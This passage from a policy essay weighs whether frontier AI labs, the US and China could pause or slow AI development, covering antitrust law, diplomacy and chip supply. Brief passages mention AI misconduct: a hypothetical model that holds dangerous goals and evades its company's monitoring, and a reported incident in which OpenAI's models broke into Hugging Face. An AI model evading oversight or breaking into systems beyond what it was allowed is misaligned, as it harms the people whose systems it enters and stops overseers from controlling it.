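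If one developer stopped, employees elsewhere who share its worries would have a reason to ask why their own employers were carrying on, which could spread the pressure to other companies. Customers are less likely to help. Supporters of the pause pointed out that Anthropic's business seemed to benefit when it refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for every legal purpose. A critic replied that this was easy to predict, but that it is much harder to see why customers would reward a company for no longer improving its product.

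Regulators can also require other companies to take a precaution that one company adopted voluntarily. Once one developer has shown that the precaution is affordable, its competitors can't easily tell a legislature that it is impossible. This works better for a testing procedure than for a halt, because if a company halts development and loses its customers, it has shown only that halting is expensive.

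However, a pause gives rivals a chance to catch up. One supporter of a pause doubted that xAI was close to overtaking Anthropic, because xAI was selling Anthropic a large part of its computing power. But if a pause meant that Anthropic no longer needed that computing power, xAI could use it for its own models.

### The objection that the move works only once

One critic of the June proposal called a lone pause a "one-time-only irreversible move" with very little chance of leading to a global one. If so, the company has to consider whether pausing later would work better. Suppose a pause has a 5% chance of leading to a global one now, and would have a 30% chance once there was stronger evidence of danger. Waiting is then better if the chance of getting that evidence before it is too late is more than one in six.

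A reader of a short story about an Anthropic pause made a related objection. In the story, five influential countries quickly sign a joint statement, although Anthropic has given the world no evidence for its decision. The reader said that if this happened today, he would think Anthropic was being irrational. He sketched a version he found more believable:

1. Anthropic's best model comes close to being able to cause a catastrophe by itself, has dangerous goals, and can evade the company's monitoring.
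2. Staff spend weeks trying to fix it and fail.
3. Through back channels, Anthropic learns that other labs have seen similar problems.
4. Outside institutes review the evidence, and Anthropic tells its competitors and then Congress that nobody knows how to build the next model safely.

This is a much stronger signal, because rivals can check the evidence against their own models. It also requires a company to keep looking for bad news while, by the reader's guess, it loses $2 billion of its value every day. Another commentator suggested that, instead of relying on back channels, each chief executive could privately register that they were worried enough to discuss a pause but not to stop alone. A go-between would then connect any two who had registered.

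The objection that a company can hold back only once applies mainly to a dramatic public halt. The company can resume training afterward, as Irving's plan allows, but if no one else paused, its next pause would cause less alarm. Smaller steps, such as withholding a model or letting in inspectors, can be repeated, and most of the evidence about how rivals respond comes from steps like these.

Supporters also argued that it matters little which company leads. If a sufficiently clever AI can solve alignment, they said, any leader will use it for that, since even a bad company wants to control its own AI. If alignment is extremely hard, any company would fail at it. This argument leaves out the cases in between, where a careful company would succeed and a careless one would not. How much Anthropic loses by giving up its place depends on how likely those cases are.

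### What rivals copied after 2023

The best evidence against premise 4 is that other firms adopted similar policies after Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. Anthropic describes its policy as the first of its kind. OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework the following May. Both, like Anthropic's policy, tied stronger safeguards to more dangerous capabilities. By the Paris AI summit of February 2025, more than 16 companies had committed to follow safety and security plans.

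California then turned part of this into law. SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and to follow it. The law also covers companies that might never have copied Anthropic voluntarily.

Anthropic can't take all the credit, because the British government was asking companies for their safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023, and OpenAI may well have been planning something similar. Still, three companies produced very similar documents within eight months, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that rivals ignore one another.

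The firms that followed Anthropic copied a procedure, though, and it demanded little of them at the time because no model was near the thresholds. Anthropic had promised to pause if it couldn't meet its safeguards, but it had not actually paused, and it has since dropped the promise. Rivals can also copy exceptions. OpenAI's 2025 revision of its Preparedness Framework has one much like Anthropic's, which lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

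No frontier developer has announced a long halt and waited to see whether the others would follow. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute asked all of them to stop training more powerful models for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed the request, but no lab paused. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, says this was because none could be confident the others would do the same. Some labs also disagreed with the request. Amodei writes that a pause made little sense then, because models were too weak for safety researchers to learn much from the extra time.

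### From a petition to Amodei's three steps

In late July 2026, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing automated AI development. The signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Anthropic and OpenAI officially endorsed the statement. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* makes clear that the signatories did not ask anyone to slow down yet. They wrote that "intense competitive pressure" kept any one lab from slowing down alone.

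The petition showed that several rival companies have worried staff, as the staff mechanism requires, but also that those staff have limited influence. On the day Zhao signed, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, complained that his competitors' talk was "overwhelmingly filled with doom".

On 12 September, Amodei published his three-step plan for pacing:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators lasting access like that of an employee. They check that it keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models as well as the finished products.
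2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked AI progress", with government help where the law gets in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed itself to the first step without waiting for anyone. The other two need partners.

Rivals responded to Dario Amodei's essay the day it appeared, according to Berkowitz (2026), *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. The essay came out at 10 a.m., and an hour later Elon Musk of xAI wrote "Dario is right". Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed at 12:30 p.m. By 7 p.m., Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had called the direction correct but said the details needed work.

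Altman went further than the others. *Sam Altman and Elon Musk back Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Wheatley, 2026) reproduces his post, in which he called the evaluators "a great idea" and promised that OpenAI "will do the same". Within three hours, a competitor had promised to match a specific precaution, a very clear case of imitation. Both companies also had other reasons to act. Altman wrote that OpenAI had been discussing pacing for weeks, and Berkowitz suggests that the companies wanted to head off a harsher crackdown, as members of Congress demanded action and Senator Bernie Sanders pushed for a forced pause.

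OpenAI's accident in July, when its models broke into Hugging Face, probably did more to change opinion than anybody's restraint. Altman said it was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", and Amodei cites it as one of his two reasons for wanting to slow down. Rivals apparently respond to evidence that they might have the same problem. This fits the reader's version of the Anthropic story better than it fits a pause without evidence.

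### The White House accord

On 29 September, Donald Trump and representatives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the president's new term for AI. According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), the companies' signatories were Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei of Anthropic, Zuckerberg of Meta, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, Musk of xAI, and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia.

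The accord sets out four layers of control for companies that train and deploy frontier models. The companies should monitor their models' abilities and alignment, including whether models break into systems without permission. An internal team and an independent outsider should each check that this monitoring works. A committee of independent directors should oversee everyone involved and make sure the company fixes the problems they find. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards.

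The White House AI safety accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. Deutscher (2026, *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*) notes that the signatories were already following several of its practices.

Amodei says the accord advocated steps similar to his embedded evaluators, and the outside check resembles them. But an auditor who visits to see whether controls work can learn much less than an evaluator who has an employee's access and watches a model in training. The reported terms include no limits on the rate of progress, which were his second step.

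Within three weeks of Amodei's essay, all the leading American developers had signed a weaker version of the precaution he had adopted alone. This is a mixed result for premise 4. The signers include Meta and xAI, where a small improvement in safety might matter most. But the companies that were already doing most of what they signed have changed very little, and outsiders can't yet tell how much the others will change.

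### Who has slowed down

OpenAI paused some model training after the Hugging Face breach. The pause can't have been very long, because OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ranked second on the Artificial Analysis index in early September. Anthropic has let in embedded evaluators and postponed its next pre-training run by about six weeks. Google, Meta and xAI do not appear to have announced anything comparable.

Ten days after Amodei's essay, *Everyone in AI wants to be stopped, so why is nobody stopping* (2026) described all the companies as still building what they said they feared. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that OpenAI launched a range of more autonomous products, including a personal assistant, on the day of the accord.

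Rivals have therefore quickly matched each other's statements and inspections, but they have been slow to match delays. OpenAI's pause followed an accident, and there is no sign that it led any competitor to halt. A defender of premise 4 could fairly restate it as the claim that one company slowing down won't lead its rivals to slow down much. The record so far is consistent with that claim but is a weak test of it, because nobody has stopped for long.

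### "They could just stop"

When companies ask the government to slow them down, critics reply that the companies could do it themselves. Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, wrote about the July petition, "It is their company. They could just stop." In September, David Sacks, who chairs the president's council of science and technology advisers, similarly told Anthropic and OpenAI that the easiest way to avoid superintelligence was "for you to agree not to build it". He added that if they didn't slow down voluntarily, everyone would know that this was a bid for regulatory capture, meaning rules that suit the companies already in front.

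Sacks is asking the companies to stop, but not because he shares their fears. He told CBS News that "this is becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*). In a Bloomberg interview summarised by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *白宫科技顾问抨击美AI巨头* (2026), he said that making products safe was a company's basic duty and that the companies seemed to be bargaining over it. He was open to transparency rules and audits, provided the auditors were really independent.

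The companies answer that a lab slowing down alone would lose its place to competitors. They add that even a joint American slowdown can't safely exceed the lead over China, because, as Amodei writes, Chinese projects will pull ahead if democracies slow by more than that. The risk of falling behind China is a reason to limit a joint slowdown, but it does little to explain why Anthropic can't slow down alone, since OpenAI and Google would still be there to keep America ahead. A single company has to justify keeping its pace by pointing to its own commercial losses or claiming that its rivals are less careful.

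Sinofsky and Sacks are right that nothing forces any of these companies to build. Yet a chief executive can sincerely want a rule that binds everyone but be unwilling to follow it alone, just as someone can vote for higher taxes without voluntarily paying extra. The retort shows that the companies value their position more than whatever safety they think a lone pause would bring. Finding out whether they also want a joint pause would require offering them one, which Sacks refuses to do. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sacks rejected an antitrust waiver "so you can form a cartel" in the same post in which he told the companies to agree not to build superintelligence.

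### Whether competitors may agree to pause

American antitrust law may forbid competing firms from agreeing not to build AI. Section 1 of the Sherman Act bans agreements that restrain trade. Courts weigh the benefits and harms of most agreements between competitors, but they condemn a few kinds without considering the justification. Agreements to limit output are a standard example, and a joint pause is, in form, an agreement by competitors to stop developing and releasing products.

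Felstead uses a scheme by the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett to show how the risk depends on the design. Under their scheme, when a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer pauses work on it and notified developers pause work on similar models. They resume once they meet agreed safety thresholds.

| Version | Legal risk |
|---|---|
| Each lab decides for itself, under public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
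| Each lab signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who can trigger pauses | Intermediate, because one lab's failed test still holds back another's products |
| The labs sign a formal agreement with one another | High, because a court may treat it as a plain limit on output |

The notices, checks and penalties that would let each lab trust the others would also be the best evidence in an antitrust case that they had made an agreement. Safety may not be much of a defence. When an association of engineers argued that competitive bidding would endanger the public, the Supreme Court called the argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient toward a pause aimed at catastrophic risks. But a company's lawyers would still have to plan for years of litigation, triple damages and suits by state attorneys general, who can sue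 even if the federal government chooses not to.

Informal support from the White House wouldn't protect developers from antitrust liability for a safety agreement. In the *Socony-Vacuum* case of 1940, oil companies said that federal officials had known about their joint scheme to prop up petrol prices, and the Supreme Court held that informal approval gave them no immunity. Congress could remove the risk by requiring developers to stop at specified thresholds, since obeying a law is not a conspiracy. More modestly, the antitrust agencies could publish guidance on which safety agreements they would accept. Felstead opposes a general antitrust exemption, and Hanley and Rao call the industry's request for one "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026).

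A pause carries the least antitrust risk when a lab decides on it alone, and competitors may generally copy one another's public decisions as long as they haven't agreed to. Antitrust law can therefore explain why no group of labs has signed a joint pause, but it isn't an excuse for any single lab not to go first.

### What makes rivals more likely to cooperate

Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield set out when a developer has reason to cooperate on safety in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). They name five conditions:

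- It trusts the others to cooperate.
- Everyone gains a lot if all cooperate.
- It loses little if it cooperates and the others don't.
- It gains little by breaking ranks while the others cooperate.
- Everyone suffers if nobody cooperates.

A simple calculation shows how these fit together. Let L be what a company loses by holding back when its rival races, compared with racing too. Let K be what it loses by racing when its rival holds back, compared with holding back too. If p is the chance that the rival holds back, the company should hold back when

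p > L/(L + K)

Suppose a company gains K by pausing instead of racing if its rival also pauses, and loses L by pausing if its rival races. If L is three times K, the company should pause only if it is more than 75% sure that its rival will too. If a shorter pause makes L equal to K, the threshold falls to 50%. This is an assurance game, in which each side prefers mutual restraint but races if it expects the other to race. If K is negative, the company would rather race even when it is certain its rival will pause, which makes the game a prisoner's dilemma. Axios called the labs' position in July a prisoner's dilemma, but Altman and Hassabis described an assurance game when they said they would stop if the others did.

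Embedded evaluators could raise p if they could report what they saw, because each company would then have better evidence of what the others were doing. The Hugging Face breach probably lowered L by making an uncontrolled race look worse to everyone. Selling shares to the public may raise L again, because a company that stops alone would then have to answer to outside shareholders. Altman said in September that OpenAI would delay its share sale until it could "make confident safety decisions". Anthropic went ahead with its sale in November.

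## Whether China would match a United States slowdown

If every American developer slowed down together, none of them could take another's place, and most of the developers still working at full speed would be Chinese. People who say America can't slow down because of China assume that China would keep going, that it would keep its present speed, and that it is close enough behind to take the lead. The evidence for these separate assumptions varies a lot in quality.

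### What the Chinese government has said

On 14 September, two days after Amodei published his plan for pacing, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun responded at a press conference. *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) reports that he said all parties should promote open and inclusive development of AI, and that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only hamper efforts to govern it.

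Guo clearly rejected the American proposal, but his answer is weak evidence about how China would respond to a real American slowdown, because nobody had offered one. Amodei runs a company and can't bind the United States. His essay also urged the government to tighten controls on chip exports to China and to crack down on distillation, in which Chinese labs train their models on the outputs of American ones. He wanted American companies to slow down only as far as their lead over China allowed. A Chinese official could reasonably read this as a plan to keep China behind.

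The Chinese government supports international cooperation on AI safety. It signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI risks in 2023, as the United States did, and proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in 2025. At a conference in Shanghai in July 2026, Xi Jinping called for shared governance rules and technical standards (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). In late September, Guo said that China wanted the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI and was willing to keep talking to the United States (Xinhua, *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue*, 2026).

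None of these statements commits China to slowing down. A government can want international rules for AI and still want its own companies to build as fast as they can. China would have reason to support international AI bodies even if it cared little about catastrophe, since they would give it more influence over technical standards that American companies might otherwise set.

### What Chinese experts have said

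The experts in Qi's article, which appeared in the state-run newspaper *Global Times*, were more scathing than Guo. Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, doubted that any company would slow down. "They all want others to slow down while they keep running," he said. Li Yong, a researcher at a trade association, thought American companies were looking for a face-saving excuse because their huge investments hadn't given them an overwhelming advantage. Zhou Mi, of a trade research academy, blamed zero-sum thinking in Washington and called for major economies to coordinate.

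These are individuals' views, though a state newspaper chose to print them. Ma's suspicion resembles what many Americans say about China, and in an assurance game such mutual distrust is enough to keep both sides racing.

China's AI researchers gave a more detailed answer on 2 December, at a forum in Hong Kong. Two days earlier, Amodei and Sam Altman had published new essays disclosing slowdowns at their own companies. Gao Wen, who directs the Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen and sits on a national committee that advises on AI strategy, replied, "Development is paramount." *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (Faisal, 2026) also quotes Gong Ke, who heads an institute that studies AI development strategy. Gong thought that evidence and market forces should set the pace, rather than a handful of chief executives. He suggested treating AI like civil aviation, where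 companies face strict safety rules but can still innovate.

Gao would, however, restrict systems that can exceed their original design parameters or change their own objectives. Those are roughly the systems that worry Amodei, and the panel agreed that the industry already has to deal with recursive self-improvement. So Gao may be closer to the American advocates of pacing than his slogan suggests. They disagree mainly about timing. Amodei wants to slow down before anyone builds such a system, whereas Gao would let development continue and restrict the dangerous cases.

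The panel's moderator, Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, raised a difficulty with Gao's approach. He warned that leading companies might not know in advance when one of their models would exceed the limits they had set. If he is right, a rule that applies only to dangerous systems could take effect too late. Gao advises the government and Xue is a prominent academic, but neither sets policy. In May, after Trump's visit to Beijing, an analysis from Fudan University (2026) called the long-term prospects for US-China cooperation on AI promising.

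### The Trump–Xi agreement

For most of 2026, the Chinese government seemed keener on talks than the American government. After the May summit, China announced a dialogue on AI without giving a date. The United States had issued no similar statement when CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* appeared. Officials from the two countries discussed AI during trade negotiations in September, and China's commerce ministry called this the first AI dialogue under that arrangement, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

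Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September, and he and Trump agreed that their governments would hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and set up a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts, which are nearly identical. The American text uses the term "super intelligence" where the Chinese text uses AI, and it gives the date of the next exchange as "by November" rather than "in November".

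The agreement left out most of the details. Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to report and what each side would have to tell the other. Nearly two months later, public statements still didn't explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Analysts in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) saw some value in the summit anyway, because its working groups could keep disputes from escalating.

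At the September summit, Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). By early October he was rejecting calls for joint safety work, The Star reported in *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026). His treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, was more positive, and said on 10 November that the two countries would share methods for testing advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). But *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) makes clear that the dialogue includes no commitment to slow AI development.

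Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi said the two countries should work together to guard against the security risks of AI and keep it under human control, and Trump called for more cooperation on "super intelligence" (Xiong, 2026, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*). The same day, Trump told the wider summit that the United States opposed global regulation that could stifle AI.

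The most concrete result, as Bessent described it afterwards, was that the two leaders agreed humans should always take part in major military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). In 2024 Xi and Joe Biden had made a narrower statement that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The new understanding might make an accidental war less likely, but it doesn't limit how fast either country trains models. Bessent said it had nothing to do with competition.

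The dialogue the leaders had promised for November got much less attention than their own meeting. In October, a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson declined to say when the dialogue would take place or who would attend, and told reporters to ask the responsible department, according to Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？*. On 24 November, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the next round as due that month. In the article, Gilad Abiri suggested that the two countries should next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. That would bring the talks closer to the question of pace, since a developer that has to meet a safety standard before release may have to wait.

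The diplomatic record doesn't show that China would refuse to match an American slowdown. Xi has been at least as willing as Trump to talk about shared risks. But talking commits China to little, and its response to a slowdown is untested because the United States hasn't slowed down.

### How long a slowdown could last before China caught up

Many American politicians think any pause would give away the lead. Mike Johnson, the speaker of the House of Representatives, said in September that a moratorium on AI development would mean losing the competitive edge to China. Bessent thinks AI labs should answer for what they create, but he also wants them to stay ahead. After the Shenzhen meeting, he called their lead the best defence against dangerous Chinese models used for cyberattacks.

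Whether Johnson is right depends on how long the pause lasts and how far behind China is. Epoch AI finds that every model to reach the frontier on its index since 2023 has been American. Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with gaps ranging from four to fourteen months.

OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, scored 146.8 on the measure behind these figures. DeepSeek-V3.2 came out more than seven months later, in December, and scored 144.6. Their margins of error overlap, so the Chinese model may have been level with o3, but it was well behind Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which had come out about two weeks before it and scored 154.0.

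Other measures make the gap look smaller. Qi cites Stanford's 2026 AI Index, which puts the performance gap between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7%, and says that the two countries' models have traded places at the top of various rankings since early 2025. This is compatible with Epoch's finding, because a model can lead on one test without leading on an average of many. The 2.7% gap is also hard to convert into months, because it could take a long time to close if the last few points on a test are the hardest to gain.

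The average may be out of date, too. JPMorgan analysts whom Qi quotes thought that Chinese open-weight models from the summer of 2026, such as Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 and Z.ai's GLM-5.3, were close to the American frontier. Epoch estimated that open-weight models were four months behind in early 2026, which also suggests that the gap was nearer the bottom of its range than the average. However, open-weight models were eight to ten months behind on private benchmarks, which suggests the opposite.

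Suppose that both countries have been progressing at the same speed, and that the United States is g months ahead. It now slows to a fraction s of its old speed, while China continues at v times its own. China catches up after t months, where

t = g/(v − s)

With g at seven months, this gives:

| American speed | China at 0.7 of its old speed | China at its old speed | China at 1.2 times its old speed |
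|---|---|---|---|
| Full pause (s = 0) | 10 months | 7 months | 6 months |
| Half speed (s = 0.5) | 35 months | 14 months | 10 months |
| Three-quarter speed (s = 0.75) | never | 28 months | 16 months |

If the gap is only four months, the times shrink by almost half, and a full pause could last four months. The times double if the gap is fourteen months.

These times assume that the United States is willing to use up its whole lead. If it wanted to keep a three-month lead, it could pause completely for four months or work at half speed for eight. The times are also based on public releases, so unreleased models on either side could change them. China would probably find it hard to speed up by 20% without more advanced chips, which American export controls are meant to deny it.

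Johnson's claim is therefore too strong if he means any moratorium. A pause of a few months would use up part of the United States' lead, and a modest slowdown could last more than two years. But he is probably right about a pause of a year or longer, unless China also stopped or its progress depended heavily on American models.

A permanent American halt is the hardest case to defend. Assuming China is certain to take over seven months later and each year of delay removes 20% of the risk, stopping makes catastrophe more likely if the Chinese builder is more than about 14% more dangerous than the American one. A national halt is still easier to justify than a halt by a single firm that a rival replaces within two months, where the threshold is below 4%. But DeepSeek's failing grade on the Future of Life Institute's safety index gives some reason to think the difference in danger could be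 larger than 14%. A slowdown that ends while the United States is still ahead avoids this problem, because an American company would still reach each new capability first.

### Whether Chinese progress would slow anyway

American companies often complain that Chinese labs copy their models, and also warn that China will race ahead if American companies slow down. *America First*, an essay written shortly after Kimi K3 came out, points out that these claims seem to conflict. If Chinese companies advance mainly by learning from American models, they can keep up with the leader but will struggle to overtake it. An American slowdown might then slow everyone, even without a treaty.

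The essay's evidence is thin, as its author admits. It treats Kimi K3 as definitely borrowing something from American models and cites the researcher Gavin Leech's rough estimate of how much of the model's ability came from each source. But the author doesn't know how confident Leech would be in his numbers, and calls the whole argument speculation. The author would like somebody to measure what share of each foreign release depends on the public abilities of American models. That is the right thing to measure, but it is hard to measure from outside because a developer can learn from another company's outputs without leaving an obvious trace.

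Epoch's estimates of computing power provide some indirect evidence. DeepSeek trained R1 with about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, while xAI used about 3.5 × 10²⁶ for Grok 3, nearly ninety times as many. Yet R1 scored about the same and came out four weeks earlier, so DeepSeek clearly didn't copy Grok 3. It could have saved computing power through better engineering, by learning from OpenAI's models, or both, but the totals don't show how much each contributed.

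There is better evidence that Chinese labs develop original techniques. In February 2024, seven months before OpenAI released its first reasoning model, DeepSeek published GRPO, a method of reinforcement learning that needs less computing power. A model writes several answers to the same question, and training strengthens whatever led to the answers that scored above the group's average. DeepSeek later used GRPO to train R1, and developers elsewhere have adopted it. *America First* likewise credits Chinese labs with several techniques now central to the design of American models. American developers can therefore also be followers in some respects.

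Chinese progress would be very unlikely to stop if the United States slowed down. Chinese researchers know how to train large models and improve on existing methods, and they have several domestic competitors to learn from. They would still lose the spillover from American labs, which could matter quite a lot when they decide how to use a limited supply of chips.

The closest thing to an American standstill so far was the 352 days that GPT-4 spent at the top of Epoch's index. Chinese companies could study its outputs during that time, and none overtook it. This somewhat supports the view that copying helps a follower catch up more than take the lead. But Chinese labs were weaker in 2023 than they are now, and American research continued in private, so the same thing might not happen again.

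The timing of any slowdown in China would also depend on what American companies did with their existing models. If they stopped training new models but kept selling the old ones, Chinese labs could go on learning from those until they had nearly caught up. If 30% of Chinese progress comes from American models, China might still draw level after about seven months, and only then slow to 70% of its old speed. Over the following year it would make a little over eight months' worth of progress instead of twelve. The table's figure of ten months for a full pause would then be too optimistic. That figure is more realistic if American companies also withdraw their best models or make them much harder to copy.

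Even if Chinese progress depends only partly on American progress, an American halt could delay China considerably, provided the slowdown began early. Suppose the United States would otherwise have reached some dangerous capability in 24 months, and a permanent American halt reduced Chinese speed by 30% from the start. China would then reach that capability about 20 months after the United States would have, instead of seven. The Chinese builder would have to be about 46% more dangerous than the American one, rather than 14%, before the halt did more harm than good. Nobody knows whether 30% is close to the true figure, and much of the case for acting alone depends on that figure.

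*America First* suggests a less demanding option, in which American companies slow the release of new abilities but not their internal progress. This might well hold back Chinese labs and preserve the American lead. But building models in private only makes them harder for others to copy and for the public to see. It doesn't reduce the danger that a company will lose control of them.

### What an agreement would need

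If China's progress wouldn't slow much by itself, a long slowdown needs China's consent. *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026), written for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, sets out the steps. Leicht thinks American companies would first have to agree on what counts as a slower pace. They could limit what models can do, how much computing power goes into research, or how a company divides its resources between selling current models and developing new ones. They would then need a way to check compliance, such as embedded evaluators or government inspectors. The government would have to approve the agreement, remove legal barriers, bind any company that refused to join, and eventually extend the scheme to other countries.

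The last of these steps is a long way off. Leicht notes that Trump isn't interested and that Congress seems unlikely to act in time. Singer adds that the science of verification is at an early stage and nobody is sure yet what is technically possible. Without verification, each government would have to trust the other, and a state can break an agreement in secret, as the Soviet Union did with the Biological Weapons Convention.

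Singer doesn't think China's refusal is permanent. He attributes it to geopolitics, especially anger that the United States might contain China's economy, and he expects the government may change its mind once Chinese companies see signs of catastrophic risk in their own models. OpenAI's breach in July had a similar effect on American executives. But Singer's prediction can come true only after China's models become dangerous enough to frighten its leaders. The headline of the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) is similarly guarded, and continues "Don't count them out either."

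### Signs that China would reciprocate

More speeches in favour of human control would be very weak evidence that China would slow down, because it can make them whether or not it intends to. Actions that require it to give something up would be better evidence.

The incident channel offers an early test. In October, Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from an account linked to China's state broadcaster, proposed that the two countries agree on what counts as a major risk, which incidents each must report, how quickly, what information to share, and what happens to a side that fails to report. These rules would go well beyond the September agreement. If the Chinese government accepted them and then told the United States about an embarrassing failure in a Chinese model, it would be giving up secrecy for safety.

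If a Chinese developer delayed a strong model because it had failed a safety test, that would also be informative, especially if American companies were releasing theirs at the time. A government order to delay one would be better evidence, since it would show that officials were willing to give up some progress. Delays caused by censorship rules or a chip shortage wouldn't count.

Trade negotiators can agree to continue the dialogue, but a deal on the pace of AI development would need officials with authority over Chinese AI companies and technical staff who could discuss how to check a training run. If China sent them and let foreign experts test a verification method at even one data centre, that would be much stronger evidence that it would match a slowdown than anything it has done so far.

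China might also state a condition for slowing down, for example that it would halt training above a certain size if the United States did the same and allowed inspections. The United States could test China's willingness more directly by making such an offer itself, with a pause shorter than its lead. If China refused, or accepted and then kept inspectors away from its largest data centres, American officials would have evidence that China would not match a slowdown, which they now mostly assume.

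## Whether chips and inspection can limit who builds

If the United States and China both held back, anyone else who wanted to build frontier AI would need tens of thousands of advanced chips. A handful of companies make those chips, their memory and the machines that print them, and nearly all of them are headquartered in the United States or in places friendly to it. Whether someone else would build frontier AI anyway therefore depends on whether these companies could refuse a buyer, and on whether inspectors would notice a builder who got the chips despite a refusal.

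### From lithography machines to electricity

The supply chain is very narrow at the start and wide at the end.

| Input | Main suppliers | Where they are | When China could replace them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme ultraviolet lithography machines | 1 (ASML) | Netherlands | Probably after 2030 |
| Making the most advanced chips | 3 (TSMC, with Samsung and Intel well behind) | Taiwan, South Korea, United States | Probably after 2030 |
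| High-bandwidth memory | 3 (SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron) | South Korea, United States | In part by 2028, but still short in 2030 |
| Data centres | Many | Many countries | It already builds its own |
| Electricity | Many | Every country | It already has a surplus |

A lithography machine uses light to print a chip's circuits onto silicon. The finest circuits need extreme ultraviolet light, and only ASML makes machines that use it. Export restrictions stop China from buying these machines, as Chhabra (2025), who is Anthropic's head of national security, told the US Senate in *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*. Chinese manufacturers can partly make up for this by exposing each layer several times on older machines, which is slower and costs more. Epoch AI doesn't expect China to produce its own extreme ultraviolet machines until after 2030.

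This holds back SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer. Its best mass-production process fits 113 million transistors onto a square millimetre, about half as many as the TSMC process Nvidia is using for its next chips. Huawei, which designs China's leading AI chips, will make about 1.5 million of them in 2026 by Epoch's estimate, against Nvidia's 5.9 million. Huawei's chips are also much weaker. Its output this year is equivalent to 880,000 H100s, the Nvidia chip that analysts use as a common unit, while Nvidia's is equivalent to 23 million, so Huawei produces less than 4% as much computing power. Nvidia's total doesn't include the chips that Google and Amazon make.

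Memory is an even tighter limit for now. An AI chip spends much of its time fetching data, so the best ones have stacks of high-bandwidth memory right next to the processor. Chinese firms bought more than 10 million foreign stacks before American controls took effect in December 2024, but Epoch expects that stockpile to run out this year. Only about 240,000 of Huawei's 1.5 million chips will use Chinese high-bandwidth memory, and half of the total will use a slower kind. If Huawei had to rely on Chinese high-bandwidth memory alone, its output would stay near 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Even in Epoch's very generous scenario for 2030, Huawei's output is only 12–18% of what Nvidia will probably make in 2028.

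Electricity constrains China less than chips do. China added more than 400 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024, over ten times as much as the United States, and Chhabra puts its spare capacity at 80–100% of what it needs, compared with about 15% on a typical American grid. *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* (Yew and Wen, 2026) reports that this extra power could help China narrow the gap. Cheap power makes it easier to run inefficient chips, but it can't make up for a shortage of chips.

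These chokepoints are strongest against countries other than the United States and China. A third country has no chipmaker like Huawei and would have to buy from companies that Washington, Beijing or their partners can regulate. Chip controls limit the scale at which Chinese developers can work, but can't stop them from building AI.

### What export controls have achieved

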